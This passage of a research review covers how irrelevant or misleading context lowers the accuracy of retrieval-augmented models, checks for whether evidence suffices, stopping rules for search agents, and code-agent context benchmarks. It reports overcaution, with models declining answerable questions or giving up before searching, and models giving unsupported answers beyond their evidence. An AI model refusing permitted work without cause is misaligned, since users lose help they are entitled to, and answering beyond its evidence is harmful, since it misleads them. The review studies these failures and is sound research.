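All seven models scored lower on MuSiQue and on the retail tasks. The results for individual models on individual datasets are harder to trust. On MultihopRAG, Gemini lost 51 points and gpt-oss-120b lost fewer than 5, but on SealQA, Gemini lost less than 2 and gpt-oss-120b lost 23. Qwen3-30B's untrained score on MultihopRAG with hard negatives is 28.0% in this comparison but 61.0% in the paper's training experiments. The appendix indicates that both tables use the same version of the model, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong or comes from a different set-up.

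The drop of "up to 80%" reported in the abstract is for the weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Lee and colleagues combine each model's 11 scores with a harmonic mean, an unusual choice of average that stays close to the lowest score. This model's combined score fell from 32.4 to 6.3, mostly because its retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the losses are smaller but still large. The DeepSeek model's score falls 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls 29%, compared with 38% by the harmonic mean.

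Most of the scores also give a model credit if any one of several attempts is right, while TauBench requires every attempt to succeed. That difference could exaggerate the contrast between question answering and tool use. Even so, an unrelated chat history disrupted the tool tasks without any misleading document. It cut Gemini's retail score from 74.8 to 40.0 but barely changed its MultihopRAG score.

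Lee and colleagues also gave the models tools, including a search tool and a calculator. The tools raised scores on the clean questions and lowered them on all three noisy versions. The researchers suggest that models trust whatever a tool returns, and that they treat wrong ideas from early steps as assumptions in later ones. This explanation fits the wrong-hint experiments on BrowseComp-Plus, but Lee and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

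They also claim that longer reasoning lowers accuracy. When they grouped questions by how closely the distractor resembled the question, the groups with closer distractors had longer reasoning and lower accuracy. But they set reasoning effort to high for every model that offered a choice, so this is only a correlation. A confusing passage could easily cause both the extra reasoning and the error.

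Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) comes closer to a test, because it compares the same models with reasoning switched on and off. It used 306 questions about long chat histories, each with a full prompt of about 113,000 tokens and a focused prompt of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. Reasoning improved accuracy on both, but every model family still did better on the focused prompts. Chroma sells search software, so it has a commercial interest in short prompts, and it presents the results mainly as charts. Its finding matches the memory-system comparison, where pasting in the history gave the lowest accuracy on the same benchmark, although the history usually included some gold evidence.

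### Length, number of documents and content

Adding passages lengthens the prompt, increases the number of separate documents, and brings in content that may mislead the model. Several experiments vary one of these factors while holding the others roughly constant.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of prompt length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler between them. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programs, and sums of three numbers from a list of 50. To check that a model could still find the facts, they had it recite them word for word. With essays as filler and a prompt of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly. That was about as many as with short prompts,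 but it answered far fewer correctly.

They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and finally blocked the model from attending to the filler. In that last version, the model could use only the facts and the question, which were 30,000 tokens apart. Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on the sums and from 62.8% to 41.7% on the multiple-choice questions. Mistral, another small model, lost between 8 and 34 points, depending on the task.

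Blank filler hurt larger commercial models much less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics, about 3 on programs, 1 on multiple choice and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. But Claude's score on multiple choice fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so it probably declined to answer or used a format the scorer rejected. Some of the loss may also come from how unusual it is for a prompt to contain tens of thousands of spaces in a row.

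In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the number of documents. They used MuSiQue, where each question comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which are needed for the answer. They removed unneeded paragraphs in stages, each time lengthening the remaining ones with text from the same Wikipedia pages. This kept the prompt the same length and the key facts in about the same place. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, while Qwen2 barely changed. All the models did much better with only the supporting paragraphs and no added text.

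Removing a document here also changes the content, because the text that replaces it comes from pages the reader already has instead of other pages on related subjects. The context may therefore contain fewer rival answers. Levy and colleagues found a hint of this when they used random paragraphs as the distractors, and the large models improved as the number of documents grew. Because the total length was fixed, adding random documents probably left less room for surplus text from on-topic pages, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that random text helps.

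Chroma varied the content of the text as well as its length. It hid one sentence in a long text, such as a remark that the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week, and asked the models about it. It also added distractors, which were near copies of that sentence in which the tip came from, for example, a professor or a high school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the text. The 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, so two prompts of equal length can differ in difficulty. Chroma has no firm explanation for the effect of shuffling.

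These results suggest that length alone is a serious problem for small models and a modest one for large ones, while misleading content hurts both. Misleading content also does more harm in longer prompts. A small model can recover much of the loss if it first copies out the relevant facts and answers from a new prompt that contains only those facts. With about 26,000 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model can find the facts, and Du and colleagues made them easy to find.

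### How extra text misleads a reader

The simplest mechanism is that a distractor contains a competing answer and the model copies it, as in the *Smokey and the Bandit II* error. When Chroma put all four near copies in a prompt, two of them accounted for most of the wrong answers, so the errors were far from random. But Claude models often failed by saying that the history contained no answer when it did, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

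When a language model generates a word, it gives each earlier word a weight, called attention. Cuconasu and colleagues examined one Llama2 error and found that the model's attention went mostly to a distractor and away from the gold passage. Lee and colleagues studied a small Qwen model on many arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added, and found that it gave those numbers more attention when it got the answer wrong. Neither analysis shows whether heavy attention to a distractor causes an error or only accompanies it.

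Cuconasu and colleagues also speculated that random text might help by preventing entropy collapse, in which the model's attention concentrates on very few words. But most of the benefit disappears with a better prompt, so little of it remains for this theory to explain.

Position is the most likely reason that added length lowers accuracy. A model keeps track of where each word is in the prompt. The filler that Du and colleagues blocked couldn't distract the model, but it moved the question far from the facts. They connect the losses to earlier work suggesting that models handle some positions worse because of how their training text was distributed.

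Yeh and Li studied prompts that contain both relevant and irrelevant documents. A model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. The list for the last token of the prompt determines how the answer begins. Yeh and Li recorded this list at different layers and reduced it to two dimensions to plot how the documents changed it.

Random documents on their own put the model in a clearly different state, and it usually refused to answer. Gemma declined 97.6% of the questions it could have answered from memory, while the version without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) declined only 3.8%. An instruction-tuned model may therefore refuse a question it could answer from memory when a search returns nothing useful.

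When one document was relevant, the model's internal state stayed close to where that document alone would put it, even alongside three distracting or random ones. Yeh and Li describe the relevant document as an anchor. The answers held up less well than the plotted states, with an average loss of 13.7 points on unfamiliar questions. A two-dimensional plot of one token can easily miss the difference between naming the right film and naming the wrong one.

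The model's internal states at each layer give a better clue to why on-topic distractors do more damage. In Llama 4, the states for prompts with random documents separated from the others by about the 23rd layer. The states for prompts with relevant documents and those with distracting ones overlapped until about the 35th layer and never fully separated. The model seems to detect unrelated documents early, but it has few layers left in which to distinguish useful documents from near misses. In the last layers, the state with a relevant document also moved back toward the state with no document. Yeh and Li interpret this as memory regaining influence relative to the evidence, which would hurt most when the model's memory lacks the answer.

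### Whether stronger models cope better

Stronger models handle length better, as the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 suggest, but their advantage with misleading content is smaller. In Amiraz and colleagues' test, a hard distractor lowered the Llama models' scores by 11.1 points at 3 billion parameters, 6.7 at 8 billion and 5.9 at 70 billion, so most of the improvement came between the two smallest models. Among Lee and colleagues' seven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best clean score but lost a larger share of it to hard negatives than Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. The three smallest models lost the most.

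Newer versions don't always score higher either. On Chroma's full chat histories, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored lower than older Claude models because they declined to answer more often. Whether that is a weakness depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which plain accuracy doesn't measure.

The reader models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact losses may not apply to current models. GPT-6.1 Sol's high accuracy on CMASS is encouraging, since its searches also returned many unlabeled documents. But that was not a controlled test, and Sol corrected nearly all its misses when given only the labeled documents, so the extra documents may still have lowered its accuracy.

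Training can also make a reader more robust. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model both for answering correctly and for quoting the useful part of a noisy prompt. Its average score with hard negatives rose from 24.6 to 33.4, compared with 31.5 when they rewarded only correct answers. Prompting the model to find the relevant material first raised the score only to 25.0. Amiraz and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts full of hard distractors, and its accuracy on the Google questions rose from 40.3% to 49.4%. Much of that gain came from prompts with no relevant passage. When a relevant passage was present, training on ordinary search results worked better.

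### How test distractors differ from search results

Several of these experiments use distractors that a search would rarely return. Chroma wrote near copies of the target sentence by hand. Amiraz and colleagues had Claude write some of their passages to contain a wrong answer, and their hard group consists only of passages that had already proved misleading. Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro both the question and the correct answer when it wrote distractors for their reasoning and alignment tasks. A typical page of search results probably does less harm than any of these distractors.

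Real passages can be more distracting than invented ones. In Amiraz and colleagues' comparison, the top irrelevant result from search with a reranker was the most distracting passage more often than any one type that Claude wrote, though for about 48% of questions some other method produced a more distracting one. The hard negatives for MuSiQue are also real Wikipedia paragraphs, and they caused some of the largest losses in Lee and colleagues' table.

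Real searches can also mislead the model in a way that these tests leave out. An agent writes its own queries, so if it has settled on a wrong candidate, it will search for pages about that candidate. The distractors it retrieves all point to the same mistake, whereas a fixed set of added passages usually suggests several different ones.

Real search results, though, often contain the answer more than once. Cuconasu and colleagues deliberately excluded other passages that contained it, so their prompts had one gold passage and up to 18 without the answer. Yeh and Li's results allow a rough comparison on questions the models couldn't answer from memory: three distractors lowered scores by 13.7 points, while the full list of 20 search results lowered them by 9.0. The full list may have held more distractors than the four-document prompt, but it could also include several relevant documents.

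## Testing whether the evidence is enough to answer

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew from annotators' labels which passages held the answer. An agent searching someone's files has no labels. If it could tell from the question and the retrieved passages alone whether it had enough evidence, it could answer, keep searching or decline accordingly. Researchers have built several checks for this since 2024. They do much better than guessing but make too many mistakes for an agent to rely on one alone when deciding whether to stop searching.

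### A definition that needs no correct answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a definition that much later work builds on. For a question Q and a context C, meaning the text the model receives along with the question:

- C is sufficient for Q if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C

The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a system can apply it to new questions. The context must supply every link in the reasoning. A text stating that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to determine where Bob was born, but it would be if it also stated that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A context that allows several answers is insufficient unless it also shows which one applies. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to determine which country Ali lives in,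 because there is a Paris in Texas, but it would be if the context also mentioned him taking the train from Paris to Marseille.

Joren and colleagues labeled 115 question-context pairs by hand to test automatic ways of judging whether a context is sufficient. They chose hard pairs, in which an insufficient context often named the people or places in the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human labels on 93% of the pairs. Checking whether the context contained the text of the correct answer agreed on 81%, but a running system can't do that because it doesn't know the correct answer.

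Joren and colleagues then had Gemini sort questions from three benchmarks by whether their contexts were sufficient. It rated 55.4% of the MuSiQue contexts insufficient, which is odd, because each question in that set comes with all the paragraphs its creators considered necessary. Cutting every context to 6,000 tokens could have removed some of those paragraphs, but a limit of 10,000 made almost no difference. Gemini was probably stricter than MuSiQue's creators. None of the 115 hand-labeled pairs came from MuSiQue, so they can't be used to check which judgment was right.

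### How the errors divided

Of the 115 hand-labeled contexts, 63 were sufficient and 52 were not. Each cell below gives the percentages of questions that the model answered correctly, declined to answer, and answered wrongly, in that order. All five models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
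| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 30 wrong answers, 21 of them with insufficient context. The counts were 19 of 21 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8 of 16 for GPT-4o. Across all five models, 62% of the wrong answers came with insufficient context. That share depends on the mix of questions the researchers chose, so it doesn't carry over to a real system. But the other 38% came with sufficient context, so better search alone would have left many errors in place.

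Joren and colleagues conclude that larger models did well with sufficient context and often guessed without it, while smaller models went wrong even with sufficient context. The first half of the table supports this only weakly. The contrast is much sharper on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. When Gemini rated the context sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 83.4% right and Gemma got 23.3%. With insufficient context, size didn't clearly matter. The small Gemini 1.5 Flash declined more often than any other model, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the most wrong answers.

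The models declined to answer less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions with no documents and 52% with them.

### Right answers from insufficient evidence

On the three benchmarks, the larger models answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly even when Gemini had rated the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues think the models' memory explains most of these cases, but they also found other explanations. A model can guess correctly when a question has only two possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members. Sometimes the context supplies one step and the model's memory supplies another. In one example, the context listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to know which of them had appeared in the television series "Married... with Children" and in what role. Some of these cases were probably rater errors, and the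 doubtful MuSiQue ratings suggest there could be many.

A system that declined to answer whenever the rater labeled the context insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the answering model's estimate of how likely it was to be right. The system declines when the predicted risk exceeds a cut-off, which a developer can adjust to answer more or fewer questions.

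Adding the sufficiency label to the model's own confidence sometimes raised accuracy on the answered questions, compared with using confidence alone at the same share of questions answered. The gain was more than 10 points for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most confident about, and more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. On MuSiQue the label added nothing for Gemma. The rater in this experiment was a cheaper model that read the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and called the whole context sufficient if any single chunk was. It would miss evidence split between chunks, which may have limited the gain.

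Training the answering model to decline worked badly. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 examples, changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 of them. After this training, the model declined about 2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8%, and answered about 75% incorrectly, up from 59.4%.

### What newer models do

Newer small models still answer when they lack enough evidence. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 downloadable models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the passages lacked the answer. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. The two most cautious models also refused to answer 18% and 27% of the questions they had enough evidence for.

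Stronger models do better, though some now err in the other direction. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have held back.

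*EarthRecord* (2026), which asks agents about land change in satellite images, includes 12 questions that the evidence can't answer. GPT-6 Astra declined in all 36 of its attempts at these, and Claude Opus 5.5 declined in 35 of 36. But on one group of answerable questions, GPT-6 Astra also declined in 38.8% of its attempts, usually after only a couple of tool calls, while Opus declined in 4.2%. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of those questions in all three attempts, and Opus answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. GPT-6 Astra apparently often concluded that evidence didn't exist when it hadn't yet looked for it.

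The prompt also affects whether a model answers beyond its evidence. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked three-part questions and supplied reference material that covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts. After Mohammadi added one sentence telling it to answer only from the material, it made none. The study has only 30 cases, all written by one person. Still, it shows a weakness in yes-or-no sufficiency labels, since material that covers two of three parts gets the same label as material that covers none.

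*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a gold passage with a plausible wrong one. According to Mohammadi's summary, telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A sufficiency check would probably not have helped, because the altered passage supports a plausible, though false, answer and is therefore still sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition.

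### Relevant passages that are not enough

Chen, Hua and Xiao illustrate the problem with the question "When was Parasite's director born?" Answering it takes two steps, finding the director and then finding his birth date. Take three passages:

- A: Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*.
- B: Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969.
- C: *Parasite* won an award in 2019.

| Passages in the prompt | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
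|---|---|---|
| A and C | No | No |
| B and C | No | No |
| A and B | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and C | Yes | No |

Passages A and C are both about the film in the question, and A completes the first step, but neither gives a birth date. Some models would still answer 1969 from memory. Passages B and C include the birth date but don't connect Bong to *Parasite*.

All three passages together are sufficient but not minimal, because A and B are enough without C. A and B plus fifty pages about the film would also pass a sufficiency check, even though such distractors can mislead the reader. A system could reduce a sufficient set to a minimal one by removing one passage at a time and rechecking, but fifty passages would need about fifty more checks, each of which could be wrong. A question can also have several minimal sets, as some FEVER claims do.

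For similar reasons, *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about products, records the minimum sufficient evidence separately from the sources an answer may cite. So a system being tested doesn't have to decline to answer when a source is missing, as long as the remaining ones are enough.

To test sufficiency checks, Chen, Hua and Xiao built pairs of evidence sets, such as A and B against A and C, in which only one set was sufficient. They counted how often a check scored the sufficient set higher, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-6 Luna, using Joren and colleagues' prompt, scored 0.784. It gave both sets the same yes-or-no label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and these ties account for most of the gap between its score and a perfect 1. When the labels differed, it usually labeled the sufficient set "yes".

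RINSE, the paper's own method, scored 0.837 and took about 37 milliseconds per question. It adds up three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model that reads the passages together treats them as enough. Building a fair test was difficult. On one of the six datasets, counting the passages alone scored 0.891, because the sufficient sets tended to be larger.

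### SURE-RAG: supported, refuted or insufficient

SURE-RAG, a system by Qiu and colleagues, checks a proposed answer along with the evidence. It labels the answer supported if the evidence establishes it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and insufficient otherwise.

First, a small language model reads the question, the answer and one passage, and estimates how likely the passage is to support the answer, refute it or do neither. It repeats this for every passage. SURE-RAG then summarizes the estimates for the whole set, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation and how much the passages disagree. A simple statistical model turns the summary into a probability for each label. Finally, the system computes a score:

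- s = P(supported) − β × u

Here u measures uncertainty and β is its weight. The system answers only if "supported" is the most likely label and s reaches a threshold. Qiu and colleagues chose β and the threshold using separate development questions.

The test set has 4,026 examples made from 900 HotpotQA questions, with five passages each on average. In the supported examples, the passages include every necessary fact along with distractors, so they are sufficient but not minimal. In the insufficient examples, at least one necessary fact is missing. For the refuted examples, Qiu and colleagues kept the evidence and changed the answer, for example by altering a date.

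| Method | Average F1 over the three labels |
|---|---|
| SURE-RAG, adjusted on development data | 0.908 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |
| One small model reading all passages together | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG without retrieval scores | 0.837 |
| GPT-4o as judge (438 examples) | 0.728 |
| Averaging the single-passage estimates | 0.652 |

Judging all the passages together clearly beats averaging over single passages. The case for SURE-RAG's particular design is weaker. SURE-RAG relies on retrieval scores that came from how the researchers built the test set, and without them it does worse than the model that reads everything together. Removing the features for disagreement, conflict or coverage of the answer's claims changed almost nothing.

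SURE-RAG was best at identifying refuted answers (F1 of 0.951) and worst at identifying supported ones (0.847). Partly complete evidence was the hardest to tell from full evidence. Removing a necessary fact lowered the estimated probability of support by 0.42 on average, while replacing the evidence with irrelevant passages lowered it by 0.80. When SURE-RAG answered only the 30% of examples it scored highest, 16.4% of those answers were unsupported, compared with 25.9% for averaging. At 70%, more than half were unsupported with every method. The results suggest that only about a third of the examples were supported, so any system answering 70% of them would get about half wrong.

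The results also didn't transfer to HaluBench, a set of longer, more natural answers, where SURE-RAG's F1 for catching bad answers was 0.334 and GPT-4o's was 0.739. Qiu and colleagues take this to mean that detecting invented content in natural answers is a different problem from checking whether evidence is sufficient in a controlled test.

### Conformal evidence sets

None of these checks comes with a guarantee. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) offers one, but for something narrower than sufficiency. Its method takes a claim and returns one set of passages that support it and another set that refute it. For example, if the claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by February 10, 2020, a version of a Wikipedia paragraph that gives 40,625 belongs in the supporting set, and a version that gives 40,627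 belongs in the refuting set.

The method needs n calibration claims for which people have already labeled the supporting passages. A model scores each passage, and the method sets a cut-off τ:

- A = 1 − (estimated probability that the passage supports the claim)
- for each calibration claim, keep the lowest A among its supporting passages
- τ = the kth smallest of these n values, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up
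- evidence set for a new claim = every retrieved passage with A ≤ τ

The developer chooses α, the acceptable failure rate. With 99 calibration claims and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the new claim comes from the same mix as the calibration claims, the score of its best supporting passage is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. That score is therefore among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time, in which case the set contains the passage. The same steps with refuting passages give the other set.

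The method therefore guarantees that the set contains at least one supporting passage with probability 1 − α or more. This holds even if the scoring model is poor, although a poor model makes the sets larger. The guarantee mainly assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new claim could have been any of the calibration claims. It also assumes that the search returned a supporting passage, so the method can't make up for a search that found none.

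One supporting passage is often not enough. For *Parasite*, if annotators had labeled both A and B as supporting, a set containing only one of them could meet the guarantee, but neither passage answers the question alone. A stricter version guarantees that the set includes every labeled supporting passage. On VitaminC, which pairs claims with revisions of Wikipedia paragraphs, the stricter version included all the supporting passages for 91.6% of claims, up from 45.7%, but the average set grew from 3.3 passages to 8.3. Both versions score passages one at a time, and Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge that their method doesn't model passages that are sufficient only together.

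On VitaminC with a 90% target, 92.1% of the sets contained a supporting passage, though on average fewer than half of the passages in a set were supporting. On FEVER, 83.3% of the sets contained a supporting passage, even though the calibration claims also came from FEVER. Shuffling the claims raised this to about 89%, so the original order had probably put different kinds of claims in the calibration and test groups.

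Jenkins and Cardei also tried the method in a small live system, where a model answered questions from search results and then split its answers into 194 claims. Search returned a supporting passage for 18 of these claims, and the method included that passage for 17 of them. But it labeled more than half of the other 176 claims as supported, and it never abstained on the 142 claims for which search had found no evidence either way.

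### Sufficiency as a stopping rule

A search agent would run a sufficiency check after every search and stop the first time it passes, so the risk of stopping too early grows with each search. Suppose a check wrongly approves 7% of insufficient pools, about the rate for Gemini on the 115 hand-labeled pairs. If the errors were independent, an agent that needed more than ten searches would have a 52% chance of stopping too early within the first ten. The true figure would be lower, because the pool changes little from one search to the next and the errors would tend to repeat.

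Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, tested such a rule on Search-R1, one of the systems in the HippoCamp comparison. In an exploratory run of 200 questions, 27.3% of the agent's searches came after it could already have answered correctly. Most of these searches were merely unnecessary, but on ten questions the agent kept searching and then answered incorrectly, so perfect stopping would have raised accuracy by five percentage points.

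Luo then trained a small model to judge whether the evidence was enough and to list what was missing. The method comes from *S2G-RAG* (2026), which also uses the list of gaps to guide the next query. On 800 new questions, the stopping rule cut searches by 3.7% and accuracy by 0.6 points. It stopped the agent early 69 times, 27 of them before the agent could have answered correctly. An earlier judge, trained only to output yes or no, ranked the moments to stop better but stopped the agent far too often, and accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5%.

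Agents also don't reliably act on their own judgments. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned passages from unrelated questions. When the tool kept failing, the agents whose judgments were recorded called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered in at most 7% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right, presumably from memory or by guessing, since the search had returned nothing useful.

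Writing the stopping rule into the prompt only partly worked. When the software enforced it, Haiku's average success rose from 50.1% to 59.8% across tests where the tool worked, failed or recovered. This rule tells the agent when to give up on a tool, which is easier to judge than whether the evidence is complete. A rule about when the evidence is sufficient would probably need enforcing too. Agents also often stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding that search agents trained by trial and error answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

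Some newer systems build the check into the software. In *Harness-Search* (2026), an agent can only propose to stop. A separate model then tries to write the answer from the evidence, and if it finds a gap, it sends the agent back to search with a note of what is missing. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a Google system that keeps searching until the context is sufficient. Both researchers had worked on *Sufficient Context*, which mentioned this use of the rater but did not try it.

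### Checking before or after the answer

A system that checks the evidence before answering can avoid generating an answer when the evidence is insufficient. When Chen, Hua and Xiao put RINSE in front of their 12 models, the share of questions with insufficient evidence that the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share with sufficient evidence that they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. If the two kinds of question are equally common, RINSE blocked about five supported answers for every eight unsupported ones.

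A check after the answer can catch mistakes that a sufficiency check would miss. On HippoCamp, ChatGPT Agent Mode attributed a pet owner's health routine to the pet, even though the records it had found may well have been sufficient. A check after the answer can also reject a correct answer that the model knew from training, which is reasonable if the user needs a source.

Small overstatements are hard to catch at this stage. Once Mohammadi told the models to stay within the material, their remaining errors mostly made the material sound more definite than it was. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged an added claim in 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 17% of the same answers. Mohammadi's blind labels agreed with Sonnet's on 22 of 30 parts and with Haiku's on 20.

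## Code repositories: the files agents open and the files they use

Code repair is easier to score than most question answering because software tests show whether the agent succeeded, so no judge model has to interpret its wording. Researchers can also record which files an agent opened, which it edited, and which it said it had relied on. These records show that agents open much of the code they need, but it is harder to measure how much of that code they use.

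### From bug report to tested patch

Requests is a Python library for sending web requests. Users could leave out a header, a line of information sent with each request, by setting it to None, Python's value for "nothing". Because of a bug, the library sometimes sent the text "None" instead. The developers fixed this with one line that removes headers set to None.

For this task, an agent receives a bug report, called an issue, and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It searches the code, reads files, and writes a patch (a set of code changes). SWE-bench, the standard collection of such tasks, uses real issues from 12 Python projects. A patch counts as a solution only if it makes the previously failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed (*SERA*, 2026). According to *UTBoost* (2025), OpenAI had 93 professional developers check SWE-bench tasks for clear descriptions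 and suitable tests, which produced a subset of 500 called SWE-bench Verified.

Prometheus, an agent that searches a graph of the repository's code, failed on the Requests issue. It read two methods of the class that stores headers but not its constructor, so its patch supplied the data in a form the class couldn't accept. The patch broke logins and cookies, and 26 tests failed.

An agent that writes a passing patch may have relied partly on memory, because many models have probably seen these popular projects in training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) rewrote the repositories so that the code looked different but behaved the same. Success on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents also took more actions, and more than 80% of the additional ones went into exploring and locating code, which suggests that familiarity with a repository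 helps agents know where to look.

### Marking the code that a fix needs

*ContextBench* (2026) adds a gold set, which it calls the gold context, to 1,136 repair tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The researchers started with 4,497 tasks from four existing benchmarks, removed duplicates, and favored tasks that few agents had solved and whose fixes were spread across several files.

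For each task, annotators started from the developers' patch and traced the functions, classes and data that the changed code depends on. They tried to include everything needed for the fix and nothing else. The resulting gold context averages four files and about 460 lines.

To test whether a gold context was sufficient, the researchers gave GPT-5 only that code and had it write five patches. If at least one passed all the tests, the context counted as sufficient, and a second annotator looked for code to remove. If all five failed, two more annotators marked the code independently, and the three agreed on a final version. Some gold contexts may therefore never have led to a passing patch.

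This is one of the few direct tests of sufficiency on real tasks, but it is lenient, because one success in five attempts shows that a fix is possible from the context, not that a model can reliably produce it. GPT-5 might also have remembered parts of the fix. A control run without the gold context would help measure this, and *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) included one in a similar test. GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability that a code change had introduced in 27.0% of attempts with the change alone and 75.1% with the gold code added.

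*ContextBench* doesn't claim that its gold contexts are minimal, since checking every smaller set would be impractical. It does test whether the gold context depends on which fix the annotators started from. For 82 tasks with more than one working patch, the contexts traced from the different patches overlapped by 95% on average.

### Five agents with the same model

The researchers ran five agents, all using GPT-5, on 500 of the tasks. mini-SWE-agent uses only basic shell commands, and Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps. SWE-agent and OpenHands have special tools for browsing files, and Prometheus searches its code graph. The scores below compare the files in each agent's final context with the gold files.

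| Agent | File recall | File precision | File F1 | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 47.2 |
| SWE-agent | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.544 | 49.0 |
| OpenHands | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.463 | 49.0 |
| Prometheus | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.403 | 51.2 |
| Agentless | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.390 | 45.2 |

mini-SWE-agent had by far the best file F1 but resolved fewer issues than three of the other four agents. Prometheus had the lowest precision and resolved the most. Across the five agents, the share of issues resolved had a correlation of 0.86 with file recall, −0.20 with precision and −0.09 with F1. The link with recall depends heavily on Agentless, which was last on both measures, and with five agents even 0.86 could be chance.

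The differences in success are also small. Prometheus solved 20 more of the 500 tasks than mini-SWE-agent. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) repeated an identical test on 70 repair tasks, and the outcome changed on six. At that rate, the totals from two runs of the same agent on 500 tasks would typically differ by about seven. Full agent runs involve many more steps and probably vary more, so the 20-task lead is at best weak evidence that Prometheus is better.

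The researchers conclude that current agents may be over-engineered for finding code, because elaborate tools did no better than simple commands. That's a reasonable reading of the retrieval scores, but three of the four elaborate agents resolved more issues than the simple one, so their tools may have helped in ways those scores don't measure.

They also write that excessive context can "introduce noise and impair the agent's reasoning". They didn't test this, but it may be true, since some kinds of extra text lower accuracy in question answering. Other researchers have tested it by showing a model a few selected files. The comparison of agents doesn't support the claim, because the agent with the least precise context did best.

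Precision here describes a list that each agent gave just before submitting its patch, when the software prompted it to name the code it had used, so it doesn't measure how much irrelevant code was in the prompt. mini-SWE-agent had to list only the specific sections it had examined to create the patch, while SWE-agent had to list source files that it had "viewed or edited". An agent that followed the second instruction literally would list more files and score lower on precision, even if both agents had read the same code.

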